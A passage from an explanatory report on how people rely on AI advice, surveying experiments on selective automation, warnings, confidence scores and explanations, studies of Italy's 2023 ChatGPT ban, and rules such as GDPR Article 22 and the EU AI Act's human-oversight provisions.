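In this experiment, help with the remaining sentences affected accuracy. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Some of these people had done the task before, which may account for part of the gain. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and worse on the others, despite on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

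The best kind of help changed as people gained experience. In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. An organisation that tests a policy on new staff may need to test it again a few months later.

Selective automation also needs an AI that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI scored 68.9% alone, and sending its less confident answers to people raised that only to 69.3%. Its confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in choosing which questions to send.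 There was also little to gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

### What a stronger model changes

GPT-4o was a leading model when the fact-checking experiment took place. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had introduced in June as the company's flagship. They collected no new judgments from people. They kept the *V*(*x*) from 2024 and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with Sol's for a random sample of 5,000 statements. (The GPT-4o figures below differ slightly from the earlier ones because they cover only this sample.)

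| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's estimate and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements the best policy leaves to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best policy leaves about one statement in seven to people, but this raises accuracy by less than half a point over full automation. Most of those statements are near the cut-offs, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Letting people overrule Sol on every statement would lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

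Withholding the AI would do much more harm with Sol than with GPT-4o. People's accuracy without AI doesn't depend on which model is withheld, so if they still scored 68.9%, they would be 17.5 points behind Sol, compared with 4.4 points behind GPT-4o.

Even this small human contribution may be an overestimate. The 2024 participants did well on statements where GPT-4o, without web search, was uncertain, but some of those were probably easy to look up. If Sol is still uncertain after searching the web, a person with Google will probably struggle too.

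Errors in the database also matter more for a model this accurate. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, and in 12 of them the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If those 20 are typical, only about 5% of Sol's answers were clearly wrong, not 14%. But Sol might have found the database online, although the researchers think this is less likely because Sol made many apparent errors. Without web search, Sol scored 80.4% alone, and the best policy scored 81.1%.

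Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, found a similar difference between stronger and weaker models. They analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points on average, so a ban would have lowered it. But GPT-4o alone was more accurate than its users, while Llama alone was about as accurate as its users.

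### Where the results may not apply

The method works best when people and the AI have different evidence. Kong and colleagues object that it doesn't account for the kind of overlap that led the radiologists to double-count evidence. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment because GPT-4o worked from memory and people could search the web. The correlation between their unaided assessments was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray share much more evidence, so *V*(*x*) might predict their accuracy less well.

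The participants were also members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might have beaten the AI on more of the statements. The statements were politically neutral, and most had a clear answer on Wikipedia. Caseworkers deciding whether a family needs help can't look up the answer and may wait months to learn whether they were right.

The researchers could calibrate GPT-4o's estimates because they knew which of the 41,969 statements were true. An organisation would need its own past cases with known outcomes to do the same, and would have to recalibrate if the model or the mix of cases changed. Without calibration, it might automate cases in which the AI's stated confidence was high but its judgments were often wrong.

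Finally, nobody in the experiment was trying to get false statements past the AI. On a social media platform, someone could reword a false claim until the AI confidently rated it true, and selective automation would then approve it without any person seeing it. A platform could have people check a random sample of the automated decisions, but the experiment did not test this.

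## General warnings compared with signals about each case

An organisation without past cases to calibrate an AI's estimates can still put the same warning under every answer, and some chatbots already have one. The warning might help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it might only make them less willing to accept any answer. General warnings about misinformation, the closest older parallel, can lower belief in true statements as well as false ones.

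### Tests of a warning on every answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that it was right about half the time on the logic questions.

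One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the model might lack the full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth saw only the reasoning that pointed to the final answer, without the answer itself. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

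| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

The reminder seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, since they rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers compared three versions with plain advice on two tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the main result for the reminder was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. One reason is that only 36% of first answers to the five-option questions were right, so people who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own.

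On the jars, the reminder's effect looked more like general distrust. People moved less towards the advice, and their estimates were no more accurate. With the reminder, they almost fully adopted 21% of the bad advice, down from 32%, and 39% of the good advice, down from 47%, although the drop for good advice could be due to chance.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on faulty AI answers and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false statements from the AI influenced them just as much.

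A warning did better in one experiment where participants could easily see the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to play clinicians and classify tissue samples as having more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which all had a 60:40 mixture of dark and light cells. Some participants first read a warning that AI systems can make biased or erroneous recommendations.

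| Experiment and group | Errors on the 10 samples with wrong advice | Errors on all 60 samples (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| First test, no warning | 30% | 3.6 |
| First test, warning | 17% | 2.5 |
| Repeat, no warning | 35% | 3.9 |
| Repeat, warning | 32% | 3.8 |
| Repeat, no AI | 4% | 1.9 |

In the first test, which had 198 participants, the warning prevented errors and did almost no harm, because people could see for themselves when advice was right and had little reason to reject it. In the repeat, which had 243 participants, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. A group without AI made about half as many errors as the others. Participants were much better at this task than the AI, so a ban on using it would have worked better than a warning.

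A separate experiment with 175 students compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students misclassified 29% of the samples if they knew nothing about its accuracy, 20% if they had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% if they had read that 20% were wrong. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Neither wording appeared to affect performance when the AI was right.

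### Extra detail and the break-even condition

Giving people more information about each recommendation may not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

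The researchers measured "appropriate reliance" as the share of final decisions that were right, which here is the same as accuracy. In the table, *f* is again the share of right advice that people followed, and *c* is the share of cases with wrong advice that people still decided correctly.

| What participants saw | *f* | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
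| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5.1 points between the first row and the last, mostly because people followed the AI's advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The explanations accounted for more of the gain than the separate verdicts, whose effect could be due to chance.

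Mishra and colleagues plot *c* against *f* and draw contours joining points of equal accuracy. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, each contour has a slope of −3, so a person can lose three points of *c* for every point of *f* they gain without becoming less accurate. This is the break-even condition for a general warning, since *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. Between the first and last rows, people gained 9.6 points of *f* and lost 8.4 points of *c*, a slope of −0.88. They ended well above the contour they started on, so their accuracy rose.

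If a warning pushed people back along the same path, they would gain 0.88 points of *c* for each point of *f* they lost. With the AI right 75% of the time, they would need to gain 3 points to keep accuracy from falling. This change would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time. At 75%, it would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice were at least 3.4 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

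Participants were already too suspicious of this AI. They overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They would have scored 75% by following every recommendation, higher than any of the four groups scored.

The separate verdicts could not have helped people spot errors in this experiment, because the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as a reason to follow the advice, while disagreement didn't change their decisions. In a real system, disagreement might signal an error, but people would first have to learn to act on it.

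### Confidence scores

People can use a confidence score to decide which AI answers to doubt, if the score is calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and AI advice with either calibrated or miscalibrated scores. Calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%), while miscalibrated ones raised it by 2% (0% to 4%). When the scores were misleading, people accepted wrong answers with high scores and rejected right answers with low scores.

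A warning that an AI's confidence scores are misleading doesn't solve the problem. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when stated confidence matched the AI's accuracy, 7.2 points when it was too high, and 6.5 points when it was too low. Only about a quarter of the people in the two mismatched groups noticed that the scores were off.

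In a second experiment, with 126 other people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters of those whose AI gave miscalibrated confidence scores now recognised the problem. People with an overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly. A general warning has a similar effect, even though this information was true and specific to that AI. People who learned that the scores were too high trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

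Models can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with a simulated AI search engine. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. However, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report in *The Decision to Verify* that overall accuracy in that experiment was still lower with the AI than without it. Other features of an answer can raise people's confidence without good reason. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

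Sources and visible contradictions give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, although people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is the effect a general warning would need to have. In the dermatology study, however, when sources seemed to support a wrong answer, they misled doctors.

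### A model that sometimes declines to answer

A model could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. People would then see fewer wrong answers, but they might also treat the remaining answers differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions.

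One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would be useful. The AI gave this group no advice on two of decisions three to six. The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's answer on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
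|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among people with lower ratings could be due to chance. The rise among self-rated experts came mostly from avoiding a decline. When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined to give advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported less mental effort, so constant advice may simply have tired the first group.

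Actual skill did not predict who responded this way. If an organisation gave a more selective AI to its most confident staff, they might accept more advice, but they would not necessarily be its most skilled staff.

This experiment can't show whether people would make better decisions if an AI declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. The researchers chose at random when the AI would decline, and all the advice it gave was sound. A real model would have to recognise its own likely errors. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was little help in identifying them.

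### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

A general warning also reaches people who already trust the AI too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured how much this matters. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering alone before seeing a simulated AI's advice and confidence. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

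When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. A general warning might have helped when trust was high but would probably have made decisions worse when it was low.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this in three settings: science questions with calibrated confidence, science questions with overconfident advice, and diagnosis. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

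| Change, compared with no explanations | Reasons for the answer, at low trust | Reasons against it, at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate reliance | 9% to 38% lower | 19% to 36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10% to 19% higher | 8% to 20% higher |

"Inappropriate reliance" here is the share of wrong advice accepted plus the share of correct advice rejected. The largest figures, 38% and 20%, come from different kinds of explanation. They also apply only to moments of low or high trust when the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so overall accuracy rose by less.

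Showing the same explanations every time was less useful and sometimes harmful. Constantly seeing explanations that supported the AI's answers made doctors less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, always showing people reasons against its answers made them do worse at moments of high trust than showing them none.

The researchers also tried delays on the science questions. Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept advice reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking helped little when trust was low.

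These results need a larger test. The explanations may have changed people's trust, so moments of low trust may not be comparable between groups. The method also depends on knowing how much each person trusts the AI. When the researchers tried to infer this from people's past interactions, their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings people gave. Most workers would not want to rate their trust after every answer, and many would not learn the right answer for months.

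### Answering before seeing the AI

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's also slows them down. They then have their own answer to compare with the AI's, which participants in the film experiment often lacked. Psychologists call steps like this *cognitive forcing*, because they make people think before accepting advice. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), such steps may reduce over-reliance, but they take more effort.

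The effect of answering first is less clear on its own. Everyone in the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Srinivasan and Thomason answered first, so neither experiment tested its effect. The trial in which doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 did compare the two orders, and doctors who answered first scored no higher.

People may also put little effort into an answer they expect to revise, which could explain the weak first answers in the kidney disease trial. A hospital that collected first answers as a safeguard might therefore get worse answers than its doctors could give.

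Bo and colleagues tested a related step, leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the AI's reasoning. In the jar-estimation task, relative to the time they had spent on the question itself, these people spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who got plain advice. They resisted bad advice more often (43% of the time, compared with 15%) but moved towards good advice less often (67%, compared with 91%). Their estimates were no more accurate overall.

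Having staff answer before they see the AI's advice gives the organisation the records it needs to find out whether they accept too much of that advice or too little, and so whether a warning is likely to help.

### When a general warning could still help

The experiments by Vicente and Matute provide the best evidence for a general warning, and they suggest that it works best when people can quickly check whether an answer is right. A warning can then prompt them to check without making them reject good advice. Even under these conditions, the warning clearly reduced errors in only one of the two tests.

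Some people don't check a chatbot's answers even when they can. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that got three of six answers wrong and let them consult any other source. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answers. A warning would be most useful if it persuaded the people who never check to start, but the experiment did not include one.

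A warning is easier to justify when an AI is often wrong or its errors are very harmful, though the case for this rests mainly on arithmetic. On the used-car figures, a warning would be worthwhile for an AI that was right 40% of the time, but an organisation would usually do better to withdraw such a tool. Very harmful errors justify a warning only if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. This might be true of an AI that proposes irreversible actions, such as deleting records, when the alternative is to do nothing.

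The wording of a warning may matter too. A warning can specify where the AI tends to fail, and Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three tasks. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that people dislike phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and prefer direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". The study asked about preferences, so it doesn't show which wording leads to better decisions.

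Any benefit may also fade. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study with 52 respondents, leaves open whether people stop noticing disclaimers after seeing them many times. Bo and colleagues suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best on new or occasional users. Their experiment took most people about ten minutes, while an employee might see the same warning every working day for years.

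## Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT

Most experiments on AI advice last minutes or hours, and the participants know that researchers are watching them. In spring 2023, everyone in Italy lost normal access to ChatGPT for four weeks. This let researchers study people's ordinary work after they lost a tool they had been using.

### What the regulator did

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after finding a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority concluded that the company had broken Italian and European privacy law, and on 30 March ordered it to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority explained the order publicly the next day. It objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues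 (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that OpenAI had 20 days to say how it would comply and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking internet addresses in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and letting people object to the use of their data in training.

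The ban came without warning, so people had no time to prepare, and it affected everyone in Italy on the same day. When people choose whether to use a tool, the keenest or most skilled may adopt it first, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from the effect of their enthusiasm or skill. The regulator acted over privacy, so the timing had nothing to do with how well Italians were doing their jobs.

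The main studies of the ban use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Researchers measure how much something changed in Italy, then subtract how much it changed over the same period among similar people elsewhere.

### Financial analysts who lost access

Financial analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the companies later publish the real figures, so researchers can check how accurate the forecasts were. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian firms. Their 2023 draft sets out the comparison for 177 analysts and 112 firms:

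1. Use the country code of each analyst's office telephone number to work out where the analyst is based. About a third were in Italy.
2. For each firm and month, record how many forecasts the analysts in Italy issued and how many the others issued.
3. Take the gap between the two groups. News about the firm reaches both, so it largely cancels out.
4. Compare the gap during the ban with the gap from January to March.

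In an invented example, analysts in Italy normally have a 60% chance of issuing at least one forecast for a firm in a month, and foreign analysts have a 70% chance. During the ban, these figures fall to 45% and 65%. The Italian figure falls by 15 points and the foreign figure by 5, so the method attributes the 10-point difference to the ban.

In the real data, the likelihood that analysts in Italy issued a forecast fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign analysts. They also issued 0.14 fewer forecasts per analyst for each firm and month, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

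The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate during the ban, which is the result that matters most for decision quality. The abstract doesn't give the size of the drop. AI-detection software also indicated that analysts in Italy were using AI less.

The method can't separate the ban's effects from those of other events that affected only analysts in Italy that April, such as the public holiday on the 25th. But Bertomeu and colleagues found larger effects among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, and a holiday wouldn't produce that pattern. Forecasts that analysts never issued are harder to account for, because researchers can't score them. If analysts in Italy skipped mainly the easy ones, average accuracy could fall without any single forecast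 getting worse. The draft also doesn't establish whether ChatGPT had been helping analysts think or only helping them write.

The ban seems to have hurt investors too. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, a sign that traders had become more worried about dealing with someone better informed. The gap widened less for firms with more foreign investors, who could still use ChatGPT.

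Shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI also did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms, after comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. That gap is far too large to be explained by one month without a chatbot, and the shares didn't recover in the two months after the service returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors were worried about future regulation, so the 9% is a poor measure of the ban's effect on people's work.

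### Conflicting results for software developers

Many programmers store their code on GitHub, a website that publicly records most of what they do on open projects. Researchers have used these records to compare Italian developers with those in nearby countries and have reached three different conclusions.

| Study | Developers | Period | Measure of output | Change during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
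| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | 2 working days before and after | Whether the developer released software that day | About 50% lower, in one group only |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | 4 working days before and after | Whether the developer did any productive work that day | No significant change on average |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 8 weeks before, 4 during and 4 after | Total of new projects, code changes and proposed changes | 6.4% lower |

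The 50% figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), but the drop it describes was small and brief. On any given day, only about 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, meaning a finished version of a program that other people can install. That share fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban and was back to normal over the next three.

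Given the standard error, the true fall could be anything from about 10% to 90%. These developers' total activity didn't change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect. The fall was the only statistically significant result among the study's 16 main estimates, and chance alone would often produce one in 16.

The two researchers later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It found no systematic effect on the average developer's output, though developers closed about a third fewer "issues" (bug reports or requests for changes).

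The results also differed by experience. Less experienced developers, those who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later, were about 8% to 9% more likely to do productive work on a given day during the ban. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these developers proposed. Experienced developers' output didn't clearly change, although they too seem to have closed fewer issues.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code whose errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned AI-written answers because too few were correct. But ChatGPT might instead have distracted novices, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

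Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. Over the longer period, losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity. When the service returned, developers did 9.6% more reviewing, discussing and reporting of problems in projects, and experienced developers accounted for more of that gain.

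Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge software work, because developers design, write, test and revise code in longer cycles. That could reconcile the two studies. A novice who loses the chatbot might finish simple work unaided in the first week, then get stuck on something harder later in the month. The benefit that Kreitmeir and Raschky found was already shrinking after two days.

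The choice of measure probably matters less. Recording only whether someone worked that day treats two code changes the same as ten, but Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted the changes. The studies may also have grouped developers differently. An account opened in 2017 was already about six years old when the ban began, so some of the "less experienced" developers were not really beginners.

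The longer study is better evidence about a month without ChatGPT, but more unrelated events can affect the result over four months than over eight working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked the equivalent week before Easter in 2022, when there was no ban, and found no similar pattern. The effect on novices is therefore unsettled. Most of these measures also cover the quantity of work rather than its quality. The one that comes closest to measuring quality is whether project owners accepted a change, and novices did better on it during the ban.

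### People who got round the ban

OpenAI blocked users by their internet address, so people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google search interest in VPNs rose in Italy by about 52 points on a 100-point scale, and averaged about 21 points above normal that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that use of Tor bridges rose by a little over 9%, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed. Tor is a network that hides users' addresses, and bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to block.

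*Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) examines how people reacted to the ban. Most of those who expressed a view disliked it, and some worked together to find ways round it. But people who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and none of these figures measures how many people kept using ChatGPT.

That number matters because the studies compare everyone in Italy with everyone elsewhere, including people who never used ChatGPT and people who never lost it. If *u* is the share of workers who used ChatGPT before the ban and *e* is the share of those users who got round it, then

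measured effect = *u* × (1 − *e*) × effect on those who lost access.

Suppose 30% of developers had been using ChatGPT and a third of them got round the ban. Only 20% of developers then lost access, so a 6.4% fall in average output across all developers would mean that output fell by 32% among those who lost access. A researcher who assumed that nobody evaded the ban would calculate a fall of 21%.

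The formula leaves out the working time people lost while finding and setting up a VPN to evade the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally gave this lost time as the likely reason for the two-day drop in releases and the quick recovery. Evasion can therefore make a ban look more harmful in its first days and less harmful after that.

Evasion of the ban could also distort comparisons between groups if experienced developers were better at it. Kreitmeir and Raschky doubt that this explains their results, because experienced developers also closed fewer issues. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether the use of VPNs or other chatbots changed their own estimates much and concluded that it probably didn't.

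Evasion may also help explain why developers recovered faster than analysts in the early studies. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms, while large companies often stop staff from using VPNs on their networks. A government considering a ban needs to know its effect with evasion included, but for an employer that can enforce its own ban, the relevant effect is the one on people who actually lose access, which is probably larger.

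### An AI platform that made some forecasts worse

A study of American analysts seems to contradict the Italian one. In December 2023, FactSet, a financial data company, added an AI platform called Mercury to its service at no extra charge. Analysts could ask Mercury questions in ordinary language, and it searched FactSet's databases and drew charts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. The data cover 46,853 pairs of reports and firms from January 2022 to October 2024.

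After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis, relative to other reports. Analysts were also more likely to publish them within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate. According to a summary of the study's 2025 version, forecast errors rose by 59%. In the September 2026 version, accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations relative to other analysts' recent forecasts for the same firm.

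The newer figure is less dramatic. By the same measure, the average forecast in the data was 0.435 standard deviations better than the typical recent forecast. A report 0.157 standard deviations worse than that average would still be better than the typical recent forecast.

The loss was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, meaning those who followed many firms, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several firms on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline.

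Xue and colleagues tested whether the information itself had got worse by training a statistical model to forecast earnings from the evidence in the reports, the firms' accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy didn't fall after the launch, even on reports by overloaded analysts. These analysts apparently had good evidence but combined it badly, as the pathologists did with the useful features they noticed on biopsy slides. The comparison between the model and the analysts isn't perfect, because the model learned from a random sample of firms and years, so it could use later patterns to predict earlier earnings.

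The researchers also could not see who had used Mercury. They knew only which reports cited FactSet, and the share that did rose from about a quarter to nearly half. The reports that began citing FactSet may have differed in other ways, although the results held when the researchers adjusted for many of the differences they could observe. Reports that cited rival data suppliers showed no similar change.

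Both studies could be right, because the two tools did different jobs. Xue and colleagues argue that ChatGPT mostly took over routine tasks such as summarising, which left Italian analysts more time to think. Mercury gave analysts more material, which took time to check and reconcile. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same analysts each kind of tool.

Some Italian analysts had presumably also arranged their work around ChatGPT by the end of March 2023, so losing it overnight may have left them worse off for a while than if they had never had it. Their loss of accuracy could result from this disruption as well as from losing the tool's benefit.

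If the American results are right, a ban on Mercury would have made overloaded analysts' forecasts more accurate but their reports thinner and slower. Analysts with time to spare would have lost the extra material and gained little or no accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest giving analysts fewer firms to cover at once and designing tools that rank conflicting evidence instead of just returning more of it.

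### What a short ban on an early model can show

The Italian studies show that some professionals had come to depend on ChatGPT within a few months of its launch, and that a sudden ban can disrupt their work. They are weaker evidence about a permanent rule. The disruption from reorganising work comes mostly at the start, so a study of the first month may overstate the disruption over a year. On the other hand, people widely expected the service to return, so a developer could leave an awkward bug until May, whereas under a permanent ban they would have to fix it without ChatGPT.

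Effects on learning could take years to appear. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers without AI tried fewer new programming languages over four weeks. If that continued, the lost learning could add up. But developers might find other ways to learn, or get better at spotting faulty code because they write more of their own.

The ban also removed only one product. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, though Google's chatbot Bard wasn't available in the European Union until July. A rule forbidding all generative AI today would take away far more.

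The model's age matters most for the finding that novices did better without ChatGPT. If they did better because it often gave them faulty code, a model that makes fewer mistakes should reduce or reverse the benefit of working without it. People also lose more by going without a stronger model, as the fact-checking calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

The ban can't show what happens when an organisation tells staff not to rely on AI answers they can still see. Italians who obeyed it saw no answers from ChatGPT, and those who evaded it could rely on ChatGPT as much as before.

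## Laws and workplace rules that require a human to decide

Italy's regulator blocked access to ChatGPT entirely. Most laws on automated decisions are milder. They let organisations use an automated tool but forbid them to leave the decision to it, or they require a person to check its output.

### Four rules in their current form

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face decisions that a machine makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, the right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests. That may include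 letting them ask for a human to step in, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

Article 22 therefore restricts deferring fully to an AI but not taking its advice. Green points out that an organisation could take the word "solely" literally and have someone approve every output without looking at it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

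Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed reforms that would loosen the prohibition, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and the European Parliament should settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 remains in force in the EU until the two agree. The United Kingdom has already replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to the reference page *Automated individual decision-making*.

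The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule their output and stop them. The people overseeing them must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't mention under-reliance. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border work.

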